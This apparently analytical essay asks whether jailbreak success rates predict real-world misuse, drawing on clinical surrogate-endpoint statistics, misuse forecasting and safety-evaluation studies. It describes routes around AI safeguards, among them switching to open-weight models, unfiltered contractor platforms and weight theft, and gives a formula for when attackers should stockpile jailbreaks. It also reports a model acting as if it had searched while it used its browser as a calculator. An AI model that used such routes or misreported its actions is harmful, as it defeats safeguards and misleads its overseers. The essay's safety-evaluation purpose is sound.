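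To test the method, Jones and colleagues had a Claude model write 100,000 requests for each of 19 dangerous chemical or biological substances, then used small sets of requests to forecast the results for large ones. When they forecast from 900 requests to 90,000, 86% of the misuse forecasts came within a factor of ten of the actual result. For forecasts about the single most effective request, across all the sizes they tried, 72% came within a factor of ten and the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude. If these two figures describe the same forecasts, the ones that missed were wrong by a factor of more than 1,000 on average. The method underestimated 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler alternative, so it errs more often on the cautious side.

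In most of these tests, the researchers counted only one particular sentence as "harmful output" because they could calculate its probability directly. But a model can convey the same information in other words, so they also ran a smaller experiment on Claude 3.5 Haiku that sampled whole responses and looked for a key term. Forecasts of whether any request would work more than half the time were right in 75% of cases.

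Jones and colleagues also calculated the aggregate risk, which is the chance that at least one of n requests succeeds when the attacker tries each once:

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) ... (1 − pₙ).

Jones and colleagues found that an attacker's chance of succeeding at least once can be high even when no single request is likely to work. With 100,000 requests that each have a one in 100,000 chance of working, it is 63%. Blocking the most effective requests does little against an attacker who relies on volume.

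The forecast gives a developer comparing two versions a separate estimate for each scale of attack. A new version with a lower average rate might still have a steeper line, making it safer against people who send 100 requests but more dangerous against those who send 100,000. However, the experiments extended the line by at most three orders of magnitude, while popular models receive billions of requests a day. The forecast also assumes that attackers do not adapt, which is probably least realistic for the most persistent misusers.

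### Misusers who can go elsewhere

A rival model limits what better safeguards can achieve, whether misusers are short of time or tries. The developer's gain lowers the success rate of people who try 20 times from 88% to 64%. If another model would let 60% of them succeed, reducing the jailbreak rate below about 4.5% sends them to that model without preventing further harm. Halving their success rate would require lowering it to 44%, which no improvement to this developer's safeguards can do.

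Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it privately, so no company can ban the user or patch the jailbreak, and users can retrain the model to stop refusing. If an open-weight model already gives similar help, a stronger safeguard on a closed model may move misuse to the open one without reducing it. The developer would see less misuse on its own service and might conclude that the safeguard works.

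The calculation depends on the lag, which is how long open-weight models take to match the help that a new closed model gives. If the lag for some kind of harm is six months, better safeguards protect for about six months against people who would switch to an open-weight model. That can still be worth a great deal, because a developer who releases a more capable model every six months, with good safeguards each time, continuously keeps the newest capabilities away from these people, though the lead stays at six months.

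A single estimate of the lag can mislead, because the lag differs by domain. Older models already write convincing scam emails, so the lag for that purpose may effectively be zero. Finding new software vulnerabilities or solving problems in a biology laboratory may depend on abilities that open models acquire later. An average lag from general ability tests would therefore overstate the value of safeguards against scam emails and understate their value against misuse in these other domains. The average may also be wrong for some groups within a domain, since an expert can make good use of a weaker model that would not help a novice.

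Some developers themselves provide the alternative that a blocked misuser turns to. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 with classifiers for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry. Help Net Security's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 is out for public use* (2026) reports that when a classifier is triggered, the request goes to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. If a misuser accepts the older model's answer, the classifier removes only Fable 5's advantage over Opus 4.8, so it can prevent at most the extra harm that advantage would have enabled.

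A misuser may also find another way into the same model. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* cites one of Anthropic's own risk reports, which disclosed that the company's biological-weapons classifiers did not run on the platforms where contractors give feedback on its models from May 2025 to April 2026. About 50,000 people had access and generated around 133 million exchanges, and many of the outside firms that vetted them could not have screened out even relatively unskilled attackers. These figures don't show that anyone misused the models, but a red team that attacked the public service would have measured a jailbreak rate that did not apply to any of these people.

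### Well-resourced groups

People with more money and expertise are more likely to get help from a model and can do more damage with it. Anthropic's *System Card* (June 2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 separates chemical and biological risks partly by who receives the help. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model. The public can use Fable 5, which has extra safeguards, and vetted partners can use Mythos 5, which has some safeguards lifted.

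A model reaches Anthropic's first threshold, CB-1, if it can significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds, such as a science degree, to produce and use known weapons with catastrophic potential. It reaches CB-2 if it can replace the scarce, world-leading experts that a well-resourced team would otherwise need to develop a new weapon. Anthropic treats Mythos 5 as having reached CB-1 but judges that it falls short of CB-2. It says the CB-2 judgement is much less clear than for earlier models, and it thinks that Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". A model below CB-2 can therefore still give valuable help to teams that already employ such experts.

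Some of the evidence comes from an exercise in which six teams, each pairing a biologist with an expert in using language models, had 16 hours to devise a defence against an engineered crop disease using Mythos 5. Two of the three teams with a general biologist outperformed all three teams with a specialist in plant disease. Graders estimated that work of this kind would have taken 72.5 working days on average without AI tools. Six teams are too few to conclude much about specialists, and no team worked without the model. The teams also only had to write a plan, not carry it out.

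In the chemical tests, Anthropic found that the model provided more capability to users with more expertise, although non-experts with the model also did significantly better than a small group with only the internet. If that pattern holds for misuse, the same successful jailbreak would help a team of chemists more than it would help a novice. The team would then have a higher P_g in the harm sum, and probably a higher D_g, so even a few attempts could account for much of the total.

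Long red-team campaigns are also less reassuring about large teams than about lone novices. According to Help Net Security, Anthropic said that more than 1,000 hours of testing on Fable 5 produced no universal jailbreak. A lone novice would need about half a year of full-time work to put in 1,000 hours, but a team of 50 could do it in two and a half working days.

The most capable attackers may not need a jailbreak. Anthropic thinks a sophisticated, well-resourced state that made a determined effort could have a significant chance of reaching Mythos 5's unsafeguarded biological capabilities, for example by stealing the model's weights. It does not currently believe such states are making this a priority. Lowering the jailbreak rate from 10% to 5%, or even to zero, would not hinder an attacker who had stolen the weights. Only better security for the weights, or a decision not to build the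 capability, would reduce the harm from such theft.

### Attackers who wait

A patient attacker who finds a strong jailbreak may choose to save it. Using a jailbreak makes the developer more likely to discover and block it, while the next model may be much more useful to attack. The blog post *Attackers are not burning their best jailbreaks (yet)* turns this choice into a small model. Let h be the jailbreak's half-life, the time after which it has a 50% chance of still working, and let τ be the time in which the capabilities of models double. The expected value of waiting Δ months, relative to using the jailbreak now, is

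U(Δ) = 2^(−Δ/h) × (1 + Δ/τ).

The first factor is the chance that the jailbreak still works. The second assumes that each doubling of capability adds the same amount of value for the attacker. Setting the derivative to zero gives the best delay:

Δ* = max(0, h/ln 2 − τ).

The post uses 4.3 months as the current doubling time. At that rate, an attacker should immediately use any jailbreak with a half-life shorter than about three months. With a half-life of six months, the best delay is about 4.4 months, which raises the expected value by 22%. With a half-life of a year, the best delay is 13 months, which almost doubles the expected value.

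If attackers behave this way, the jailbreaks that developers see in use are weaker than the best ones available, and a safeguard that stops all known attacks may fail when a more capable model arrives. Observed misuse could also be a misleading measure of how well safeguards work. If a developer gets better at finding and blocking jailbreaks, and the half-life of a jailbreak falls from six months to two, attackers who had been waiting should now use the ones they have. Recorded attacks could therefore rise just after the defences improve.

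The formula simplifies by assuming that the attacker doesn't discount the future, has no deadline, and cannot use the jailbreak sparingly while keeping it secret. The post cites an estimate that undisclosed software vulnerabilities survive for a median of about five years. Under the formula, a jailbreak that lasted as long would be worth saving for almost seven years, but few real attackers would wait that long.

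There is little evidence that anyone is stockpiling jailbreaks. The post's author considers it reasonably likely that some very well-funded groups do, by analogy with the stockpiling of software vulnerabilities, but doesn't document a case. Anthropic (2026) describes misuse that it disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Only one case involved its Fable or Mythos-class models, and that was illicit distillation, the unauthorized use of a model's outputs to train another. This could be because attackers were saving their best methods, because the new safeguards worked, because misusers found the older models good enough, or because Anthropic failed to notice some of the misuse. Fable 5 had also been public for less than three of the nine months, and Anthropic chose cases that were notable rather than typical.

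## Testing whether the proxy predicts the outcome

If the uplift model's assumptions about misusers are right, a lower jailbreak rate should reduce harm. Doctors once had an equally plausible argument for a group of heart drugs, but when researchers tested it, they found that the drugs were killing patients.

### The CAST trial

People with arrhythmias, or irregular heartbeats, die of cardiac complications at almost four times the usual rate, so drugs that suppress arrhythmias seemed likely to save lives. Molenberghs, Alonso and colleagues (2014) recount in *Statistical Evaluation of Surrogate Endpoints in Clinical Studies* that the US Food and Drug Administration approved three drugs, encainide, flecainide and moricizine, because they suppressed arrhythmias effectively.

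The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) began in 1987 to test whether the drugs prevented deaths. According to the review *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease*, 755 patients received encainide or flecainide and 743 received a placebo. All had frequent premature heartbeats and had survived a heart attack in the previous two years. The researchers stopped the trial early, after an average of ten months, because patients on the drugs had 3.6 times the risk of dying from an arrhythmia (95% confidence interval 1.7 to 7.9) and 2.5 times the risk of dying from any cause (1.6 to 4.5). *Wide Spectrum of Flecainide Toxicity* notes that the drugs had suppressed the premature beats. A second trial, of moricizine, ended in 1992 because more patients were dying on that drug too.

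Molenberghs and colleagues trace such failures to the belief that association with the outcome is enough to make a surrogate good. A regulator also needs a treatment's *effect* on the surrogate to reliably predict its effect on the outcome. A developer who sees that harm follows successful jailbreaks and concludes that fewer jailbreaks will mean less harm is reasoning as the regulators did about arrhythmias.

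### Tests that use a single trial

The simplest test of a surrogate S is its correlation with the true outcome T,

r = cov(S, T) / (SD of S × SD of T).

Xu, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Surrogates in Individualized Treatment Rules*, show how badly this can fail. In their example, high values of both S and T are good. Treatment raises everyone's S by 1 and lowers everyone's T by 1. Half of the people also have some favourable trait, unrelated to treatment, which raises both S and T by an amount *a*. With random noise of variance 1 in each measure, the correlation is

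r = (a² − 1) / (a² + 5).

If *a* is 10, the correlation is 0.94, but the treatment harms everyone it appears to help. Something similar could happen with jailbreak rates. Companies that take safety seriously may have both low jailbreak rates and good systems for catching misusers. The companies with the lowest rates would then also have the least misuse, even if lowering the rate did not itself reduce misuse.

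In 1989 the statistician Ross Prentice proposed a stricter standard. Under his definition, S is a valid surrogate if a test of whether the treatment affects S is also a valid test of whether it affects T. He then derived four criteria that researchers can check. Let Z be 1 for patients who get the treatment and 0 for the others. Leaving out the random errors, the criteria use four equations:

- S = μ₁ + αZ
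- T = μ₂ + βZ
- T = μ₃ + γS
- T = μ₄ + β_S Z + γ_Z S

The treatment must affect the surrogate (α is not zero) and the outcome (β is not zero), and the surrogate must be related to the outcome (γ is not zero). The treatment must also have no effect on the outcome among patients with the same value of the surrogate (β_S is zero). If a drug prevents strokes only by lowering blood pressure, a patient who takes it should have the same risk of stroke as an otherwise similar patient who has the same blood pressure without it.

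The last criterion is nearly impossible to establish, because failing to find a remaining effect does not prove that there is none, and a small trial will usually fail to find one. Prentice himself considered the criteria too strict for most real cases. The criteria also exclude trials in which the treatment had no significant effect, although a treatment that changes neither the surrogate nor the outcome is consistent with a good surrogate.

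To apply Prentice's criteria to jailbreaks, a developer would have to know whether each attempt succeeded (S) and whether harm followed (T). The red team's attempts never lead to harm, and investigators seldom learn what real misusers do after the conversation ends.

In 1992 Freedman and colleagues replaced the yes-or-no test of β_S with the proportion of the treatment effect that the surrogate explains:

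PE = (β − β_S) / β.

If a drug prevents ten strokes per 1,000 patients, and four of those remain unexplained after adjusting for blood pressure, PE is (10 − 4)/10, or 60%. Because PE is divided by β, it is unstable when the treatment has little effect. If the drug prevents one stroke per 1,000, and the adjusted estimate happens to show it causing two, PE is (1 + 2)/1, or 300%. Molenberghs and colleagues note that the confidence interval for PE tends to be very wide unless the trial is large or the effect is strong. Neither is likely when the outcome is rare misuse.

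### Comparing effects across many trials

A single trial gives one effect on the surrogate and one on the outcome. It can't show whether the next treatment that improves the surrogate by the same amount will improve the outcome too. In 2000, Buyse and colleagues therefore set out a method that uses many trials. If trial i has an effect αᵢ on the surrogate and βᵢ on the outcome, the method asks how well the α values predict the β values. In its simplest form, the measure is

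R²_trial = d_αβ² / (d_αα × d_ββ),

where d_αα and d_ββ are the variances of the two kinds of effect across trials and d_αβ is their covariance. A value of 1 means that the effect on the surrogate predicts the effect on the outcome exactly, and a value of 0 means that it gives no linear prediction at all. A second measure, the individual-level R², describes how closely the surrogate and the outcome go together among patients after allowing for treatment.

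Trial-level R² measures only the strength of the relationship. It would be 1 even if every safeguard change that lowered the jailbreak rate increased misuse in exact proportion. The smallest gain that predicts any benefit also depends on the relationship's direction and slope.

The method also needs more trials than researchers often have. Molenberghs and colleagues applied it to five trials of a schizophrenia drug, and the full statistical model could not produce an answer. Simpler versions could, but a line through only five points tends to fit too well. When they grouped the patients by their 176 doctors instead of by trial, R² was consistently lower.

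There is no official R² threshold for accepting a surrogate. In *Evaluation of Individual and Trial Level Association Metrics*, Ge, Shohoudi and colleagues (2026) describe one team's standard for a blood-cancer surrogate, which required an R² above 0.8 by at least one of two methods and not below 0.7 by either, along with limits on the uncertainty. Ge and colleagues then simulated sets of 10 to 30 trials in which they knew the true R². When it was 0.30, the estimates averaged about 0.39. When it was 0.95, they averaged only about 0.70, so a surrogate that good could easily have failed the team's standard.

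### Four kinds of validity

In 2026, *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?* applied this method to testing language models, treating each change to a system as a trial. It distinguishes four claims people make when they call a test valid. The right-hand column applies these claims to jailbreak rates.

| Level | What it compares | Question for a jailbreak rate |
|---|---|---|
| Output | Single responses | Does the judge agree with people about whether an attack succeeded? |
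| Cross-system | Different models | Do models with lower rates also do better on some independent measure? |
| Unit | People or attempts within one trial | Does a safeguard change affect harm only by changing which attempts succeed? |
| Trial | Many changes | Do changes that lower the rate more also reduce misuse more? |

A release decision depends on the trial level, but most checks on jailbreak tests, such as having people reread the responses, are at the output level.

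The paper also proves that neither unit-level nor trial-level validity implies the other. Suppose a drug affects strokes only through blood pressure, but lower pressure protects patients in half of the populations studied and harms frail patients in the other half. Blood pressure explains the whole effect in every trial, but a fall in pressure in a new trial doesn't predict whether patients will benefit. Now suppose a second drug lowers blood pressure and separately prevents blood clots, with the two effects always in the same proportion, and only preventing clots helps patients. The fall in pressure then predicts the benefit perfectly across trials, although it explains none of the benefit within any of them.

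The paper applies the trial-level test to real data, but the data are about news headlines, not AI safety. A language model rated how clearly each headline told readers what they would get, and the outcome was how often people clicked in randomized experiments. Across 183 headline changes, R² was only 0.023 after correction for measurement noise. This weak relationship is unsurprising, since a clear headline isn't necessarily an appealing one, but it shows that a score can be measured precisely and still predict the outcome poorly.

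### How harm can double while the jailbreak rate falls

In the surrogate paradox, a treatment improves the surrogate but worsens the outcome, as in CAST. The paradox could occur with jailbreaks simply because the jailbreak rate combines different groups of misusers.

Suppose casual misusers make 95% of attempts and do no serious harm, while persistent misusers make 5% and do all of it. Both groups initially succeed 10% of the time. The developer then adds a filter that stops crude requests, and also makes the model more willing to help in long technical conversations, because legitimate researchers had complained about refusals. The casual rate falls from 10% to 2%, and the persistent rate rises from 10% to 20%. For 10,000 attempts, the results are:

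| Group | Attempts | Successes before | Successes after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Casual | 9,500 | 950 | 190 |
| Persistent | 500 | 50 | 100 |
| Total | 10,000 | 1,000 | 290 |

The pooled jailbreak rate falls from 10% to 2.9%, so the developer can report a 71% drop in successful attacks even though harm has doubled.

The measurement here is accurate, and every harmful act still requires a successful jailbreak. If each success by a persistent misuser leads to one harmful act, the correlation between success and harm across attempts even rises, from 0.21 to 0.58. But the share of successes that led to harm rose from 5% before the change to 34% afterwards. Checking Prentice's last criterion would reveal the problem, because the risk of harm after a success now depends on which version the misuser attacked. A developer could also detect it by measuring the two groups separately, if its red team could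 imitate persistent misusers well.

Statisticians have conditions that rule the paradox out, but Hsiao and Parast (2026), in *A Functional-Class Meta-Analytic Framework for Quantifying Surrogate Resilience*, point out that checking them in a finished study is of limited use, because researchers who have measured the outcome already know whether the treatment did harm. They want to know whether it will do harm in the next study, where they will measure only the surrogate. Hsiao and Parast use several finished studies to estimate how the relationship between surrogate and outcome varies, simulate many plausible versions of it for the new study, and count how often the treatment does harm. For jailbreak rates, this would require finished studies that recorded both the rate and the misuse.

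### What a validation study would need

A validation study for jailbreak rates would treat each change to the safeguards as one trial and record its effects on the jailbreak rate and on misuse. The developer would measure the jailbreak rate with the same attacks, number of tries and scoring rule throughout, and would estimate the judge's errors separately for the old and new safeguards. The fairest way to measure the effect on misuse is to give the new safeguards to a randomly chosen half of users for some weeks and leave the other half with the old ones. Comparing misuse before and after the change would be easier, but the number and skill of attackers may change in the meantime.

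Randomly assigning safeguards also has problems. A misuser with several accounts could find one with weaker safeguards and use only that one, so the developer would have to randomize by person rather than by account, as far as it could tell which accounts belonged to the same person. For the gravest harms, the developer might also be unwilling to leave half its users with safeguards it believes are worse.

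Random error is probably the greatest difficulty. It weakens the observed relationship, so that

observed R² = κ_S × κ_Y × true R²,

where κ_S is the share of the variation in measured effects on the proxy that is real, and κ_Y is the same share for the outcome. *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?* gives an example in which a true R² of 0.6 appears as 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.24.

Misuse data would be much noisier. Suppose safeguard changes typically raise or lower misuse by about a fifth (a standard deviation of 0.2 on a logarithmic scale). If the developer confirms about 50 cases in each half of its users, the random error in the comparison is √(1/50 + 1/50) = 0.2, as large as the real variation, and κ_Y is 0.5. With five cases in each half, κ_Y is 0.09, and even a perfect proxy would have an R² of only 0.09. Statisticians can subtract the expected noise, but the corrected estimate may still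 be inaccurate. In the paper's simulations with 200 changes, when the noise variance was twice the real variance, estimates of a true R² of 0.5 were typically off by 0.28.

The developer must also decide in advance which changes to analyze together. Suppose it pools small adjustments to the model's instructions, which barely affect either the jailbreak rate or misuse, with new classifiers, which greatly reduce both. A line through the two clusters will look convincing even if the jailbreak rate does not predict misuse within either group. In an example constructed in the paper, R² is zero within each of two classes and 0.81 when they are pooled.

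Even a validated relationship between the proxy and misuse may not last, because attackers adapt. A developer that releases every change with a good enough score, and measures misuse only for doubtful ones, will not notice if good scores stop leading to less misuse. The paper proposes continuing to run full experiments on a random sample of the changes that would otherwise go straight to release.

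No one appears to have published a study of this kind for jailbreak rates. Serious misuse is rare and hard to observe, and companies tend to change the model, its classifiers and their enforcement rules at the same time, so it is hard to attribute a change in misuse to any one of them. Most of the existing data are confidential. Until that changes, developers have to rely on outcomes between a red-team score and real harm.

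### Harmful responses in real traffic

One such outcome is how often a released model gives harmful responses to its users. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, all at OpenAI, 2026) compares test results from before release with the rate of disallowed responses in ChatGPT afterwards. The study used about 1.3 million conversations with four GPT-5-series models, from August 2025 to March 2026, and a language model graded the responses.

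One set of tests consisted of difficult prompts from real users that had made earlier models misbehave. Williams and colleagues checked whether the failure rate on these prompts moved in the same direction as the rate in real use, for nine kinds of disallowed content and three model updates. It did in 16 of 27 cases. Among the 13 cases in which the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the two rates moved in the same direction in seven, about as often as expected by chance. Three of the six mismatches were for extremism, where the tests found no failures in any of the four models while the rate in real use went from 0.1 to 4.6 per 100,000 responses.

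Some large gains on the tests came with little or no improvement in real use. Between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, the failure rate on test prompts about non-violent wrongdoing fell from 7.7% to zero, while the rate in real use fell by only 14%, from 13.2 to 11.4 per 100,000. Between GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, failures on test prompts for sexual content fell by 41%, but the rate in real use rose by 67%.

A rough trial-level calculation from the published figures gives an R² of about 0.35. It measures changes on a logarithmic scale and uses 23 cases, leaving out the four with a test rate of zero. On the fitted line, halving the failure rate on the tests corresponds to a fall of roughly a tenth in the failure rate in real use. Neither number deserves much weight, because the 23 points come from only three model updates. Failures rose in all eight of the remaining categories in one update and fell in all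 eight in the next, so the categories are far from independent. However, noise in the rates probably makes the relationship look weaker than it is.

Williams and colleagues propose a better test, called deployment simulation. They take real conversations with the current model, cut each off after a user's message, and have the new model write the next response. The simulation predicted the direction of change in 20 of the 27 cases, and in 12 of the 13 with larger changes. Across 60 combinations of behaviour and model, the predicted and actual rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale.

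That correlation is weaker evidence of accuracy than it seems, because some kinds of misbehaviour are always much more common than others, so a forecast that repeated the previous model's rates would also have correlated well. For GPT-5.4, the simulation was no more accurate overall than this forecast, although it was more accurate in 8 of the 11 categories whose rates changed by at least a factor of 1.5. Its largest error was a 21-fold underestimate of how often the model used its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 responses, and the actual rate was 35.2.

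The method has more serious limits when it is used to predict misuse. It counts disallowed responses, which are only a proxy for harm. Like any test of limited size, it will probably miss very rare failures. The simulated conversations are also based on people's conversations with the old model, so they leave out whatever attackers would try against the new one.

### Trials of what people can do with a model

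Researchers can get closer to harm by measuring what people achieve. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, argue that safety testing should measure a person and a model together. They object that a red-team exercise ends as soon as harmful content appears, so nobody learns whether a user could have done anything with it or could have managed as well with a search engine. They want experiments with at least three conditions: people with ordinary tools, the model alone, and people with the model. The model-alone condition shows whether people contribute anything or merely pass on its answers. The main result is the uplift ratio,

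U = performance of people with the model / performance of people without it.

If nobody succeeds without the model and somebody does with it, U is infinite. Vaccaro and colleagues treat this as a warning that the model has created a new ability, but that conclusion seems premature in small trials of difficult tasks. If none of 76 people succeeded without the model and one of 77 succeeded with it, U would be infinite because of one person, who might have succeeded anyway.

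*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest such trial in a physical laboratory, and the results were much less dramatic than biology benchmarks had suggested. The trial randomly assigned 153 people with little or no laboratory experience to two groups. One group of 77 could use the internet and leading language models with safety classifiers switched off, while the other 76 could use only the internet. For eight weeks, the participants worked alone with harmless materials on tasks that together modelled the steps needed to produce a virus.

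The main measure was how many participants completed all three core tasks. Four people (5.2%) did so with the models and five (6.6%) without, a difference that chance could easily produce. The group with the models had numerically higher success rates on four of the five individual tasks, and for 21 of the 22 intermediate steps tracked, more of its members reached the step. In an analysis planned after the results were known, Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks and estimated that the models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62.

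The trial was too small to rule out a moderate effect. Far fewer people finished than the researchers had expected, so it had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. It would almost certainly have detected a fivefold increase in the success rate, which Vaccaro and colleagues suggest as a possible level of concern.

In the trial, high scores on capability proxies did not translate directly into help for novices. The models of the time outperformed experts on some biology benchmarks, and surveyed experts and skilled forecasters had predicted success rates of 27% with the models and 12% without. Benchmark questions are written in technical language by people who know what to ask. Many of the novices struggled to get accurate answers from the models, especially about DNA sequences, and both groups rated YouTube as more useful than any single model. AISI's larger estimate,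 a 4.7-fold increase in the odds of success, was for writing a protocol, and models seem to help more with that step than with laboratory work.

The result also implies a limit on what safeguards could have achieved against these novices. If the models made success 1.4 times as likely, blocking all access to them would have prevented about 30% of successes on a typical task, so reducing the jailbreak rate could not have prevented more than that. At the top of the interval, the limit would be 62%. These limits apply to the models of mid-2025 and to people with four hours of training in using them. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst case, and newer models may help much more.

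Each trial supplies only one data point for a trial-level analysis. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest using the results of many trials to predict new models' uplift from their benchmark scores, which would test capability proxies at the trial level. But they find that existing uplift studies often have small samples or no control group, and differ too much to compare.

Validating a jailbreak rate this way would require a different experiment, in which some participants get the old safeguards and others the new ones. If 6.6% of participants succeeded with the old safeguards and half as many with the new ones, detecting the difference would take about 530 people per version, by the usual power formula. Testing twenty safeguard changes would take more than 20,000 participants, each spending weeks in a laboratory. Shorter tasks with higher success rates would take far fewer people and less time,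 but researchers would then have to show that those tasks predict the longer ones.

### Counting cases of misuse

Developers also publish reports of misuse that they have found and stopped. These cases involve real misusers, which no laboratory study can offer, but they can't validate a jailbreak rate, because a rate needs a denominator. The number of cases in a report is roughly

cases = attempts × success rate × share detected × share published.

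The number of misuse cases a developer reports depends on how many attempts misusers make and how many successes the developer detects, as well as on how well the safeguards work. If misusers make 1,000 attempts against the old version, 10% succeed, and the developer detects and publishes a fifth of the successes, it reports 20 cases. If 5% of the same number of attempts succeed against the new version, but better monitoring detects two fifths of the successes, the developer again reports 20 cases, although successful misuse has halved. If attempts had also doubled, it would report 40, and readers might conclude that the new safeguards had failed. Reported cases may also fall because misusers have learned to hide better.

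When developers publish only selected notable cases, as Anthropic did in its 2026 report, even the proportions of different kinds of misuse may be unrepresentative. Such reports may also include attempts that the safeguards blocked, in which case better safeguards could raise the number of reported cases.

A developer's internal records could be more useful. The developer could count all confirmed cases of misuse under a fixed definition, estimate the number of attempts from a random sample of conversations, and measure its detection rate by having staff misuse the model from test accounts that its investigators don't know about. If the investigators found 12 of the 40 test accounts, the developer could estimate that it detects about 30% of similar misuse, though careful criminals are presumably harder to find than staff.

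One well-documented published case can still disprove a claim that nobody uses a model for a particular kind of crime, and the red team can copy the attack it describes.

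## Calculating the smallest gain that predicts a benefit

If a developer had records of how many past safeguard changes had each affected the jailbreak rate and misuse, it could calculate how far the next change must lower the jailbreak rate before it can safely predict a fall in misuse. This amount is the surrogate threshold effect, the smallest effect on a surrogate that predicts a non-zero effect on the outcome. Burzykowski and Buyse (2006) proposed it in *Surrogate threshold effect* because R², the usual measure of how well effects on a surrogate predict effects on the outcome, is hard to interpret. A regulator cannot tell from an R² of 0.8 whether a particular drug has improved the surrogate enough to predict a benefit, but can compare the drug's effect on the surrogate with the threshold.

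### Finding the threshold

Statisticians plot each past trial as a point, with its effect on the surrogate along the horizontal axis and its effect on the outcome along the vertical. They fit a straight line through the points and draw a prediction band around it. The band is the range in which the next trial's effect on the outcome should fall, usually with 95% probability. The threshold is the effect on the surrogate at which the lower edge of the band rises above zero.

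Take some invented figures for jailbreaks. On average, every 10% fall in the jailbreak rate has gone with a 5% fall in misuse, and individual changes scatter around this line with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. If the developer knows the line almost exactly, the lower edge of the band for a fall of x per cent is

0.5x − 1.96 × 10,

which reaches zero when x is about 39. A developer who halves the jailbreak rate can therefore predict a fall in misuse of 25%, with a range from about 5% to 45%.

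Researchers often draw a narrower band, the confidence band, which shows only how uncertain the line itself is. The line describes the average of many changes, so this band is too narrow for a developer about to release one. With a hundred or so past changes, it might extend just two points either side of the line, and its lower edge would rise above zero at a 4% fall in the jailbreak rate. The predicted fall in misuse at that point is 2%, but with a scatter of 10 points, there is a 42% chance that a single change would not reduce misuse at all.

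More trials shrink the confidence band towards nothing, but not the prediction band. Molenberghs, Burzykowski and colleagues (2008), in *The Meta-analytic Framework for the Evaluation of Surrogate Endpoints in Clinical Trials*, divide the variance of the prediction into three parts. One comes from measuring the new treatment's effect on the surrogate and another from estimating the line. The third is

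(1 − R²) × variance of the outcome effects,

which remains even after infinitely many trials of infinite size. With an R² of 0.6, the surrogate leaves 40% of the variance unexplained, so the standard deviation of the prediction is still 63% of what it would be with no surrogate at all.

*Meta-Analysis of High-Dimensional Surrogate Markers* (2026) also recommends prediction intervals, because a surrogate's purpose is to predict the effect in a new trial. But these intervals are less exact than they look. *Evaluation of Surrogate Endpoints Based on Meta-Analysis with Surrogate Indices* (2025) warns that with few trials, they depend on strong assumptions about how effects are distributed, and that having so few trials also makes those assumptions hard to test.

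Using a threshold of 39% also assumes that the fall in the jailbreak rate is known exactly. A developer can allow for measurement error by requiring the whole confidence interval to be above the threshold. For the developer's halving of the jailbreak rate, the interval ran from about 31% to 64%. Its lower end is below 39%, so the developer could not yet claim a predicted benefit. If the two measured rates stayed the same, it would need about 2,800 attempts per version to do so.

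### Thresholds in colorectal cancer

Buyse, Burzykowski and colleagues (2008), in *Individual- and trial-level surrogacy in colorectal cancer*, calculated thresholds from 20 randomized trials. The outcome was overall survival, the time until death. The surrogate was disease-free survival (the time until the cancer returns or the patient dies) for early disease, and progression-free survival (the time until the cancer grows or the patient dies) for advanced disease. They compared treatments by hazard ratio. A hazard ratio of 0.93 means the event happens at a 7% lower rate on the new treatment.

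The ten trials in early disease had 10,255 patients, and the effects on the surrogate and on survival had a correlation of 0.94. The fitted line was

log(hazard ratio for death) = 0.02 + 0.97 × log(hazard ratio for recurrence or death).

The threshold was a hazard ratio of 0.93. At that point, the line predicts a death rate about 5% lower, and the 95% prediction band just reaches zero benefit.

The ten trials in advanced disease had 3,089 patients and an even higher correlation, 0.99. But a drug needed a larger effect on the surrogate to predict a benefit, a hazard ratio of 0.86 or less. The line was flatter, with a slope of 0.81, and the smaller trials probably made it less certain. Choosing the surrogate with the higher correlation would therefore have meant choosing the one that needs the larger gain.

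The result for advanced disease also depended heavily on one 150-patient trial that showed unusually large benefits. Without it, the correlation fell to 0.74 and the threshold to 0.77, so a drug would have to slow progression by 23% rather than 14%. Buyse and colleagues looked for a flaw that would justify excluding the trial and found none.

They also warned that newer drugs, which work differently from the chemotherapy in their data, might not follow the same line. An analysis by Shi and colleagues of 22 more modern trials with 16,762 patients supports the warning. The two measures were only modestly correlated, according to The ASCO Post's *Modest Correlation of Progression-Free and Overall Survival*. *A framework to evaluate surrogate endpoints at the trial level*, which reviews validation studies up to 2024, found consistently high-quality evidence only for disease-free survival, the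 surrogate for early disease, with a median R² of 0.92. It rated progression-free survival a low-quality surrogate in advanced disease.

A threshold also depends on the size of the trial that will use it. *Evaluating surrogates for overall survival in the adjuvant treatment of bladder cancer* calculates that a relatively small trial would need a hazard ratio of 0.46 for disease-free survival to predict a significant gain in overall survival, while 0.66, a smaller improvement, would be enough in a large trial.

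Medical decision-makers don't often calculate the smallest gain that predicts a benefit. *Use of surrogate endpoints in health technology assessment* (2024) examined 18 cancer appraisals by NICE, which advises England's health service on which treatments to fund. The appraisals relied on 37 surrogates but quantified the link to the final outcome for only two of them.

### A threshold for language-model products

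*When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?*, which Mårten Schultzberg of Spotify published in October 2026, adapts the threshold to changes in products built on language models. The proxy is an eval, a test of the system's answers before release. The outcome comes from an A/B test, an experiment that gives the new version to a random share of users. Schultzberg wants a rule that uses the eval alone to decide whether to release a change, drop it, or send it to an A/B test.

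His running example is an invented customer-support agent. The eval measures the share of replies that correctly resolve a customer's problem, and the outcome is the share of problems that stay resolved for seven days without help from a human. The company has a log of 200 past changes with both effects. In percentage points, the quantities are:

- μ_S = 0.5 and μ_Y = 0.05, the average effects of past changes on the eval and on the outcome;
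- V_S = 4 and V_Y = 0.09, the variances of the true effects on each;
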